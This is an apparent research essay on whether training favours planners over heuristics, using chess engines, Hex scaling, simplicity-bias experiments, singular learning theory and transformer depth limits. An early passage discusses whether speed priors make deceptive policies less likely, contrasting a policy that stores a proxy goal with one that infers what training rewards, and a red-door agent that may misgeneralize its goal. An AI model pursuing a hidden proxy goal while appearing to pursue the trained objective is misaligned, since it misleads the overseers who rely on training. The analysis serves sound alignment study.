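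No computer could run either program, and a limit on steps rules out such cases. With a million steps, brute force can find only programs for which ℓ + s is below about 20. But Christiano's argument also applies to better search methods. If a local search, which improves a program by small changes, can find a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps, the search scores 500 plus p under S_Kt, while the program itself scores at least 1,000. Each bit of the inner program's length adds half a bit to the search's time penalty, while each doubling of the inner program's running time adds a full bit. The inner search therefore gives speed twice as much weight, relative to length, as the prior that selected it does. Breadth-first search has the same advantage over brute force in the mazes, where it finds a 40-bit route with a time penalty of about 12 bits.

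*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* replies by comparing the penalty for storing a useful fact with the penalty for working it out again by search. Its author expects storage to carry the smaller penalty at most reasonable exchange rates between length and time, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one, but calls this intuition vague. The post also questions whether one search would keep handing work to another. It is unclear why the inner search would find a strategy that the outer one could not have found with a little more effort, or how a search could tell within a single episode that it should hand over the work. The author knows of no example of such repeated delegation in nature or human development.

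The claim about storage is more convincing for facts that a policy uses every time it acts, such as its goal, which it can store once and use in every maze, than for routes, which differ from maze to maze. Even for the goal, the comparison depends on how steps are converted to bits. If storing the goal takes 100 bits and working it out takes a million steps, those steps add only about 20 bits to the penalty under the logarithmic charge, but 1,000 bits at one bit per 1,000 steps. The post mainly compares two policies that both search, one that stores a stand-in for the training objective and one that has to work out in each episode what training rewards. A speed penalty that favours the first policy may make deception less likely without making search less likely.

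The post proposes training with a small limit on running time and raising it only when performance is poor. With 100 fixed mazes and an initial limit of 1,000 steps, a lookup table solves every maze, so the limit never rises. If training keeps supplying new mazes that no simple rule can solve, the table fails. Doubling the limit twice, to 4,000 steps, then allows enough time for breadth-first search. Brute force would need another 29 doublings.

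## What do board games show about trading program length for running time?

Chess provides measured program lengths and running times to replace the invented ones in the maze examples. Some chess programs search many moves ahead but take up only a few thousand bytes. Some neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters play well without looking ahead. Endgame tablebases store the result of every position with only a few pieces.

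### A small search program and a large network

4ku is a chess program that kz04px wrote to fit into 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. The smallest build takes 3,937 bytes (31,496 bits), according to kz04px's *4ku*, and has to include the rules of chess, the search and the heuristics for judging positions. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, gave version 5.1 an Elo rating of 3059 in its May blitz list, 733 points below the strongest program, Stockfish 17.1. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91%. Other programs of this size also play well. Ice4 won a contest for such programs with 43.5 points out of 48, and 4ku came second with 40, according to Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine*.

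The smallest build of 4ku is compressed C++ source code, and its byte count excludes the decompressor and compiler it needs. But a chess program can be this short without them, since Masaitis's *4k.c* is an executable file of at most 4,096 bytes that uses no compiler or outside library when it runs.

These sizes are only upper bounds on description length. Masaitis (2023) put version 1.0 of *4ku* at about 2600 on CCRL's scale in January 2023. Version 5.1 is about 450 points stronger under the same size limit, and there may be even better programs of this length that nobody has written.

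In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes about 4.3 billion bits, or 137,000 times as many as 4ku. They had the search program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million games between people, which produced 15.3 billion scores, and the network learned to predict these scores. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it cannot have done well just by memorizing the scores.

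The policy scores every legal move with the network and plays the best. In the narrow sense used here, this is a search one move deep, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without explicit search. The policy in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) avoids even this one-move search. Its 243-million-parameter network ranks all the moves in a single pass, and the policy plays the top one.

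| Player | Size (bits) | Computation per move | Elo rating |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 4ku | 31,496 | About 3 seconds on one processor core | 3059 (CCRL blitz) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 4.3 billion | 427 billion operations | 2299 against programs, 2895 against people |
| Monroe and Chalmers's large network | 3.9 billion | 12.8 billion operations | 2347 (matched to the 2299 above) |
| Seven-piece tablebases | About 150 trillion | One lookup per legal move | Perfect, but only with seven pieces or fewer |

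The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so they do not show whether 4ku is stronger than the networks. The transformer's rating on the chess site Lichess differs by almost 600 points depending on whether it plays people or programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) adds that online ratings are well above ratings from in-person games, and that nobody has tested such networks in games with long thinking times.

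Stockfish's ratings give a rough idea of how far the scales may differ. Stockfish 16 has a rating of 2935 in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, and CCRL rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. Part of this gap is a real difference in strength, because CCRL tested a newer version on eight processor cores. Depending on how much of the gap comes from the scales, 4ku's tournament rating could be anywhere from about 2200, slightly below both networks, to more than 700 points above them.

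The transformer doesn't appear to use less computation than 4ku, even though it looks only one move ahead. CCRL gives each player two minutes plus one second per move, which comes to three seconds per move in a 60-move game, or about 10 billion clock cycles. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that the transformer needs 427 billion operations per move. The comparison is rough because a processor can carry out several operations per cycle.

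The transformer's advantage is its low serial depth. It has 16 layers, and most of the operations within a layer can run at the same time. On a specialized chip, it takes an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move. A penalty on total work therefore affects the transformer very differently from a penalty on depth.

A smaller network can also save total work. Monroe and Chalmers trained one with 6 million parameters, which needs 214 million operations per move and is rated 2105 on the tournament's scale. At 16 bits per parameter and one bit per step, it scores about 310 million, compared with about 10 billion for 4ku if each clock cycle counts as a step. With a logarithmic penalty, the small network scores about 96 million and 4ku about 31,530. Changing the penalty reverses the ranking, as in the mazes, although these two programs may not play equally well.

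### A long table with a short description

The Syzygy tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and take up about 18 terabytes. A player can look up the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result. This takes almost no computation, but the tables don't cover positions with eight pieces.

Despite their size, a short program can generate such tables by working backwards from checkmate:

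1. List every position and mark those in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if there are legal moves but all of them lead to positions that the opponent wins.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes, then mark the remaining positions as draws.

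The generator starts with the smallest endings, because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces. 4ku fits the rules of chess and much else into 32,768 bits, so suppose the generator is the same size. The tables then have a description length of at most about one four-billionth of their stored size.

Suppose the generator runs for 2^60 steps, or about a billion billion. Levin's complexity adds only 60 bits for this running time, so the generator's total is still far smaller than that of the stored tables. If each step added one bit instead, the generator's total would be nearly 8,000 times that of the tables. A policy that has to move within seconds could not run the generator at all. If no short program can produce the tables quickly, they are deep in Bennett's sense.

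A short program that can't store endgame tables has to search forward from the current position, which doesn't always work. In the comments on Masaitis's *4ku 3.0* (2023), one person complained that the program sometimes failed to win with a king and queen against a lone king. Another described a game in which it also had a rook, gave the rook away and eventually drew. The second commenter suspected that CCRL's ratings miss such failures because its testers end some games before checkmate.

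A table for king and queen against king would prevent the first failure. Three pieces on 64 squares, with either side to move, give at most 524,288 positions. At eight bits each, the table takes 4.2 million bits, or 133 times the size of 4ku. Treating mirror images and rotations as the same position would reduce this to about 17 times. A heuristic for driving the lone king to the edge of the board would be much shorter but still use some of the 4,096 bytes.

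The large transformer also has trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score, however many moves it took, so the policy may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish to choose among the top moves when the position was overwhelmingly won, so the policy's ratings include a little help from a search program.

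Like a tablebase, a trained network can have a short description because a short program can generate it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The rules, the training program and the random numbers it used are enough to reproduce the network, and a short program can supply the random numbers. The transformer's description would also have to include the 10 million human games, or a way to produce them. If running time didn't matter, a policy could repeat AlphaZero's training before every move instead of storing the trained network.

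### Exchanging training for search in Hex

AlphaZero also provides a way to measure how far training can replace search. Like AlphaGo, it uses a network to guide a tree search. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can learn from games played with search.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 such models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair. Jones anchored the ratings to a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

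Jones trained all the models with a search tree of 64 nodes. For the 9×9 board, he then varied the tree at play time from one node to 512 and recorded how much training and play-time computation each level of strength required. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the play-time computation needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. This continued until the tree had only one node, which left no search to remove.

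At this rate, whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how many moves the policy will make. Suppose training takes as much computation as searching for a million moves. Ten times as much training adds the computation of searching for another nine million moves but saves 14/15 of the computation for each move, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. Stockfish spent 8,864 days of computation producing the chess transformer's training scores, enough to choose about 500 million moves directly by the same method.

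Jones had expected computation at play time to be much less effective than computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The exchange rate relates running time to training computation, not program length. Jones varied training computation by changing the networks' depth and width and the length of the training runs. A longer run can improve a network without adding parameters. The result therefore supports the claim that training can do work in advance, but it doesn't show how many bits of heuristics are needed to replace a given amount of search.

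It is also unclear whether the same rate applies to harder games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar increase in playing strength with more training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this result is separate from the exchange rate.

### Switching off the search

In chess, AlphaZero-type programs become much weaker when their networks play without search. The table includes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same method. The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which uses its own rating scale, so only the differences within each row are meaningful.

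| Program | Network alone | With search | Searches per move | Loss without search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 400 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 400 | 566 |
| The 2026 self-play program | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 | 1,593 |

A 566-point loss means the network alone should score less than 4% against the full program. Looking one move ahead recovers part of the loss. When a policy used the network's estimate of who was winning to evaluate the position after each legal move, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 1992 and Leela's from 2292 to 2418.

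The benefit of further search gradually declines. In the 2026 program, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move added 137 rating points, compared with an average of 319 for each tenfold increase starting from one search. More search also did not fully make up for a smaller network. A much smaller network trained to imitate the full one was rated 2873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached about 3114 with 10,000.

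These losses might exaggerate the need for search, because the networks learned to guide a search, and a network trained to play without one might do better. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training a Leela network for about 2,000 more steps on the results of games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength stayed the same or improved only slightly. Training only on puzzles raised puzzle accuracy further but lowered the network's playing strength by about 260 rating points. Lack of practice at playing without search therefore probably explains little of the loss, although 2,000 steps is a short test.

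Better heuristics have not made search unnecessary at the highest level of chess, where Leela and Stockfish both use it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength, and that Leela then beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

### Why chess favours short search programs

The rules of chess are an unusually short world model. LeanChess' *Lean Introduction* describes a chess program of 288 bytes, or 2,304 bits. If an environment's world model took a billion bits, adding it to both 4ku and the large transformer would reduce the ratio of their sizes from 137,000 to about five. The rules are also exact, so prediction errors don't build up over a long plan as they can with a learned world model.

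A network can play without an external search and still search internally, so the networks' success doesn't show that heuristics are enough. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines this further.

Ruoss and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own transformers, that deeper networks may have learned to carry out the repeated steps of a search across their layers. They compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved between 79% and 82%. But heuristics that build on one another would also need several layers, so they could also explain the improvement.

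## Does neural network training favour simple functions?

4ku's developer deliberately kept the program under 4,096 bytes. A neural network's developers choose the number of weights before training, so the file is the same size whether the network learns a simple rule or a complicated one. If training nevertheless favours short descriptions, something other than a deliberate size limit must produce the preference. The main proposal is that simple functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than complicated ones do.

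### More weight settings for simple functions

Suppose a computer accepts only programs of exactly 20 bits and ignores any bits that follow an instruction to stop. A rule that needs 5 bits leaves 15 bits free, so 2^15 (32,768) programs compute it. Only four programs compute a rule that needs 18 bits. A 20-bit program picked at random is therefore 2^13 (8,192) times as likely to compute the 5-bit rule as the 18-bit rule. A simplicity prior would give the same odds, but here every program has the same weight and nothing penalizes length.

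Something similar happens in a neural network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a neuron always outputs zero, the weights on its outgoing connections can take any value without changing what the network computes. A function that doesn't need that neuron therefore has more weight settings that produce it. Wentworth's claim that compact policies fill a larger volume of parameter space depends on this kind of freedom.

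Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes a function f. They adapted a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function with a complexity of 100 bits has a probability of at most 2^−100. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. It implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, but it doesn't prove that networks are biased at all.

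Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether networks favour some functions over others, using a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice.

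The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression. It counts the new chunks needed to build a function's list of answers from start to end, so a repetitive list gets a low score.

### Random weights and trained weights

Networks are trained by gradient descent, which could favour different functions than drawing weights at random does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They repeated this a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each time when the network made no errors on its 10,000 training images. They recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as even or odd,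 and a network this large could learn any of them.

For comparison, they estimated how often networks with random weights would produce each labelling, counting only networks that fit the training images. Such networks are too rare to find by chance, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of extremely wide networks. The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the probability for both trained and random networks, and the two probabilities for a given labelling usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Other architectures gave similar results on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias is present before training starts and that gradient descent adds smaller effects.

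These experiments didn't show that the simplicity bias made the networks generalize well, because the researchers couldn't change its strength. Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by using networks with an S-shaped activation function called tanh, in which larger starting weights weaken the bias. They trained ten-layer networks of this kind on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the rest. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. Choosing at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on the test inputs.

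The weakly biased networks still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The strongly biased networks came close to this. But if each extra bit divides the probability by only 2^0.9, functions 100 bits more complex get about 1,000 times as much probability in total.

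### The distance from these measures to a planner

These results help estimate how many extra bits it takes to halve a policy's weight, which the comparison of planners and world models left open. In the strongly biased networks, it took roughly one bit of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Applying this figure to planners would be risky, because no function in the experiment was complicated enough for a planner to shorten its description. A function with seven input bits can be written out in 128 bits, whereas 4ku takes 31,496.

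The image experiments used larger networks but a different measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio. This is the share of images for which a small change to the image can change the network's answer. It measures how smooth a function is, but a planner's behaviour needn't be smooth, because closing one corridor in a maze can change the best first move.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also misses many short programs. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but they would score about as complex as random digits because they contain few useful repetitions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several complexity measures correlated with probability but differed in which regularities they captured. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that any predictor that can run must correspond to a computable measure of description length, and Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.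 A bias towards smooth or repetitive functions could even work against search when the best actions follow from a short program but look irregular.

These experiments also don't show whether training favours search, because P(f) adds up all the weight settings that produce the same behaviour. A planner and a lookup table that always act alike therefore count as one function. Comparing them requires measuring the volume of weight space around each solution.

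### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with these volumes. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts by spreading its belief over all weight settings and then shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The free energy of a region of weight space is low when the learner ends up giving that region a lot of belief. After n training examples, it is approximately

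n × loss + λ log n,

where the loss is the average prediction error per example at the best setting in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The number λ is called the learning coefficient.

λ measures how quickly good settings become scarce as one demands greater accuracy. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving ε requires about λ more bits to specify a setting. If a weight w adds w² to the loss, it has to lie within √ε of zero, and it contributes ½ to λ. A weight that adds w⁴ contributes only ¼, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. A network with a billion weights can therefore have a λ far below half a billion.

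A simpler solution can have an enormous advantage over an equally accurate one and still lose to a slightly more accurate one once there is enough data. Suppose a planner's region has a λ that is 100 lower than that of a set of heuristics, but its loss is 0.001 higher per example. After a million examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 to the planner's free energy and the lower λ subtracts about 1,382, so the learner favours the planner. After two million, the higher loss adds 2,000 and the lower λ subtracts only about 1,451, so the learner favours the heuristics. If the losses were equal, the learner would favour the planner by n^100 to 1, or 10^600 to 1 after a million examples.

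λ is related to description length but isn't the same. In a discussion under *Proof idea*, a post from February 2025, one commenter explained that unused parts of a program leave directions in which the weights can vary freely. Under suitable ways of representing programs as continuous weights, λ is therefore at most about the program's length. It can be lower, for example when a program corrects errors in its own code and so tolerates small changes.

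### Bushnaq's bound

In September 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, the commenter who had suggested a link between small weights and short descriptions, published a bound on the errors of Bayesian learning in *From SLT to AIT*. It compares the learner with any single reference network. Let s be the share of weight space whose networks match the reference network's log-probabilities to within ε bits on every possible input. Over n examples,

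learner's error ≤ reference network's error + nε + log₂(1/s),

with all errors measured as total bits. The proof is short. The matching networks start with a share s of the learner's belief, and each gives the observed data at least 2^−nε times the probability that the reference network does. The learner's prediction averages over all networks, so it gives the data at least s × 2^−nε times the reference network's probability. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

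For example, if one weight setting in 2^10,000 matches the reference network to within 0.001 bits per example, the learner's total loss over a million examples is at most 11,000 bits higher than the reference network's, or 0.011 bits per example.

Bushnaq's bound still applies when conditions change because, unlike standard singular learning theory, it doesn't assume that all examples come from the same distribution. But it offers limited reassurance about the agent trained to reach red doors. The learner in the bound keeps updating after each example, while a deployed policy may have fixed weights. Even for a learner that keeps updating, the bound limits only the total error, so much of the 11,000 bits of error it allows could occur soon after the doors turn blue.

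Bushnaq derives a similar bound for programs of a fixed length that must finish within limits on time and memory. All programs start with equal weight, and a short program can be padded in many ways, as in the 20-bit example. The length of the reference program then replaces the last two terms of the bound. This is a simplicity prior with limits on time and memory.

If networks behaved like these programs, Bayesian learning on networks would favour short programs that run quickly enough. Bushnaq splits this idea into two conjectures:

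- **Programs can match networks.** A learner that uses time-limited programs predicts about as well as any reference network, with an added penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network.
- **Networks can match programs.** A learner that uses networks predicts about as well as any time-limited program, with an added penalty for building a general-purpose computer out of weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

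The compression argument needs the second conjecture, because only that one guarantees a short searching program a substantial share of weight space. Bushnaq had hoped to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back, since these can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory. The difficulty was that unused weights still had to stay within limits. In his construction, neurons store the program's bits, and a large negative input called a bias switches off the neurons that a short program doesn't need, but very large incoming weights could switch them on again.

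As a result, each bit of program takes more than one bit to specify in the weights. In the discussion under *Proof idea*, Bushnaq gave a version of the bound in which the number of weight bits per program bit grew with the network's width, though he thought a better construction could reduce it. If that number were 100, a 5,000-bit planner would be guaranteed a share of only 2^−500,000 of weight space, before counting the simulated computer. For networks without loops, *Proof idea* suggests that λ corresponds more closely to circuit size than to program length.

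### Small weights and short descriptions

Vendrov objected that weight decay favours small weights, which needn't mean a short description. He also doubted the volume argument. If most of a large network's parameters were free to vary, he reasoned, a model like GPT-3 should compress into 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. But he said that in practice performance dropped sharply after a reduction of about half.

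Bushnaq replied that even half would be a lot of freedom, and that a free direction in weight space doesn't always mean that a weight can be removed. Suppose a network depends only on the product of two weights, which has to be 6. The weights can be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any of infinitely many other pairs, but neither can be zero. Limited compressibility is therefore weak evidence against the volume argument.

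A theorem now supports Bushnaq's suggestion that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) covers networks that apply the same weights in a loop and store each weight with a fixed number of bits. For these networks, the smallest possible weight norm, a measure of the weights' total size, matches Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic factor.

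Fixed precision matters here because it rules out tiny weights. In the earlier example, weight decay favoured heuristics with 10,000 weights of size 0.1 over a planner whose squared weights added up to 900. If the smallest nonzero weight is 0.5, the heuristics' squared weights add up to at least 2,500, and weight decay favours the planner.

This is a strong answer to Vendrov for looped networks at fixed precision, but most networks differ in important ways. A standard transformer doesn't loop within a single pass, and common number formats allow weights much smaller than 0.5. Training with weight decay also balances the size of the weights against prediction error and may never find the smallest possible weights. A looped network with small weights can also be slow, because it can repeat the same loop many times.

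Developers could also choose a training objective that directly favours short descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that such objectives exist for transformers, with guarantees of nearly optimal compression in the limit. This result doesn't establish whether standard training already favours short descriptions.

### Simplicity depends on the architecture

Changing a network's activation function can change which functions it learns easily. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions optimized for particular tasks. Each was a curve of straight segments joining about 50 points. They repeatedly trained new networks with the current curve, then adjusted the curve to reduce errors on data held back from training. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rose and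 fell along straight lines between training examples.

For image classification, ReLU was already close to the best choice. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at an activation function much like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. The optimized activations produced more complex functions and closed the gap.

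The results on arithmetic matter more for search. In addition modulo 27, the answer starts again from 0 after 26, so 20 + 6 is 26 but 20 + 7 is 0. A short program can compute this, even though the answers jump suddenly. Networks with optimized, wave-like activation functions learned the task about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A single activation function optimized for 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, on a scale that reflects both accuracy and speed of learning.

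ReLU networks, at least small ones, therefore seem to favour smooth functions more than short programs. Teney and colleagues mainly tested simple networks, although they also cite evidence of a simplicity bias in transformers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explaining generalization by a simplicity bias assumes that simpler solutions are better. The tabular and arithmetic tasks show that whether they are better depends on what counts as simple.

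The architecture can also determine which of two equally good rules a network learns. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the right answer. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph indicated the answer. Changing the activation function made networks rely more on the photograph. A similar bias could determine whether the agent in the red-door maze learns to seek doors or red things.

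### Short programs that gradient descent can't find

Even if a planner fills a larger share of weight space than other solutions, gradient descent may not reach it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) considers a procedure that draws random weights until they fit the training data. If a share p of weight space fits, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so for a share of 2^−5,000, no computer could make enough attempts. Gradient descent is practical because it follows small improvements, but it can miss solutions that small improvements don't lead to.

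Parity is the standard example. Suppose a lamp is connected to 100 switches and is on when an odd number of switches in some unknown subset are up. Describing the subset takes 100 bits, one for whether each switch matters. A Bayesian learner needs only slightly more than 100 random examples to find it, because each example rules out about half the remaining subsets. Each example is also a linear equation in odd-even arithmetic, and Gauss-Jordan elimination solves these equations quickly.

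Gradient descent has trouble because a network that tracks all but one of the relevant switches is still right only 50% of the time, since the last switch reverses the answer half the time. With 50 relevant switches out of 100, there are about 10^29 possible subsets and almost no signal to show which are close to the correct one.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews results showing that two-layer networks can learn parity when it depends on only a few switches. With three relevant switches out of 100, for example, there are only 161,700 possible subsets. The results also show that more data, wider networks and more computation can partly substitute for one another. Learning becomes easier if the task rewards intermediate steps, such as getting one switch right, then two, then three. The review also describes new work in which transformers' strong simplicity bias prevents them from learning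 the right rule on some noisy data sets.

In Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry's *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that what gradient descent can find matters even more than the Bayesian prior. He thinks training favours the most efficient solution it can reach by modifying an earlier one. A network that already had suitable concepts of language and logic might learn parity indirectly, but probably not in the most compact way. Lucius Bushnaq agrees that learnability matters a lot and calls his comparison of deep learning with Solomonoff induction a simplified first approximation.

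The experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't contradict this. A network can get better at recognizing digits one feature at a time, so gradient descent has a path to the solutions that fill most of the volume, but it has no such path for parity. Kaarel Hänni suspects that very wide networks, like those used in the Gaussian process comparison, don't learn intermediate variables. He also suspects that, on functions of bits, they behave more like curve-fitting than like a search for short programs. He warned that his calculations could be wrong, but if he is right, such networks are weak evidence about planners, which need intermediate results such as the predicted outcome of each action.

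*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) cites evidence of another obstacle. Trained transformers generalize well on tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, but worse on tasks that need more flexible memory. Breadth-first search needs such memory because it has to record the cells it has reached. One suggested explanation is that gradient descent leaves small errors in the weights, which add up over a long computation.

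Whether learning to plan resembles learning parity depends on whether partial planning helps. In chess it does, since looking just one move ahead improved the play of AlphaZero's network. Training could therefore reward each small improvement in a network's ability to look ahead.

Partial planning also helps in the ten-turn hash game, where the player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. Moving at random wins half the time. Trying both options on the last turn raises this to 75%, and trying all four combinations on the last two turns raises it to about 94%. But planning doesn't help unless the player computes the hash function exactly. Gradient descent would probably fail at this game because it couldn't learn the world model, even though the planner could develop gradually.

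## How does a network's limited running time shape what it learns?

Even if gradient descent can find a planner, the planner has to finish within the network's running time. A standard network computes its output in one forward pass, in which every layer multiplies its inputs by all of its weights, whatever their values. A 32-layer network therefore takes as long to apply a wall-following rule as to compare a thousand routes. If it has settled on an action by layer 5, the other 27 layers still run and pass the action along. Training scores only the output, not how early the network computed it. The closest match to this setup is a simplicity prior with a time limit, as in Vendrov's example of a fixed budget, and the limit here is the number of layers.

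Speed can still help indirectly, because algorithms share a limited number of layers within the pass. Independent computations can run side by side in the same layers if those layers are wide enough to hold the numbers for both, but a computation that needs another's result has to run in later layers. A policy that uses 10 of its 32 layers to read a map has at most 22 left for planning, and reading the map in fewer layers would leave room for a deeper search.

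### Each further step needs its own weights

A feedforward network, like a circuit, has no loops. Each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step twelve times in a row takes twelve sets of weights. If one step of search, which extends every promising route by one move, takes a million parameters, then twelve steps take twelve million.

| Successive steps | Feedforward network (parameters) | Looped network (parameters) | Time penalty under S_Kt (bits) |
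|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| 12 | 12 million | 1 million | 3.6 |
| 24 | 24 million | 1 million | 4.6 |
| 100 | 100 million | 1 million | 6.6 |

Doubling a computation from 12 steps to 24 adds one bit to the penalty under S_Kt. In the feedforward network, it adds 12 million parameters, or 192 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. Without loops, each extra serial step makes the network's description longer, so the penalty on running time is much closer to a penalty on circuit size than to a logarithmic speed prior.

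The compression argument is weaker for feedforward networks because it counts the planner only once. A feedforward network needs a copy of the planner for each successive step, and may also need several copies of part of the world model. A planner that looks twelve moves ahead has to predict the result of each move before it considers the next, so twelve different layers may need the weights that make the prediction. In a maze, these copies add few weights, because the map arrives as input and the rules of movement are short. A policy that stores a city's street plan in its weights would need copies of the plan in several layers, or would have to retrieve the relevant streets early and pass them through the later layers. A heuristic that uses the same world model once doesn't need these copies. The network also has to learn each copy separately, because improving the weights in layer 7 doesn't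 improve those in layer 8.

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, reuse weights across positions in their input but not across layers, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A transformer reads its input as a list of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and each layer applies the same weights at every position in the list. A mechanism called attention lets each position gather information from the others.

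If each cell of a 900-cell maze has its own position, one layer can mark every open cell next to a marked one, using the same weights for all 900. But a 20-move route takes 19 rounds of marking, which require 19 layers. Wide, parallel search therefore needs few parameters, while search in which each step depends on the previous one needs many.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can do with long inputs. They assume that the network's numerical precision, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A constant-depth circuit, whose gates can test whether at least k of their inputs are 1, can then reproduce the whole forward pass. The circuit gets larger as the input grows, but it performs no more sequential steps for ten million symbols than for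 ten.

Computer scientists widely believe that such circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time, though nobody has proved this. If they're right, such transformers can't exactly solve large planning problems in a single pass. They also can't solve large systems of linear equations, which require no search. The limit therefore applies to long serial calculations in general, not just to search.

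The result concerns exact solutions and inputs that grow without bound, so a transformer might still plan well in mazes of ordinary size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the same researchers work out how far a given number of layers can go. One of their examples is deciding whether a path connects two of n junctions. Breadth-first search needs a round for each step of the path, but their transformer doubles the distance it covers in each round. If a path of at most 8 steps leads from A to B, and another leads from B to C, then a path of at most 16 steps leads from A to C. Five doublings are enough for a 20-move route. The whole construction takes

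18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 32 layers for 128 junctions and 38 for a maze of 900 cells.

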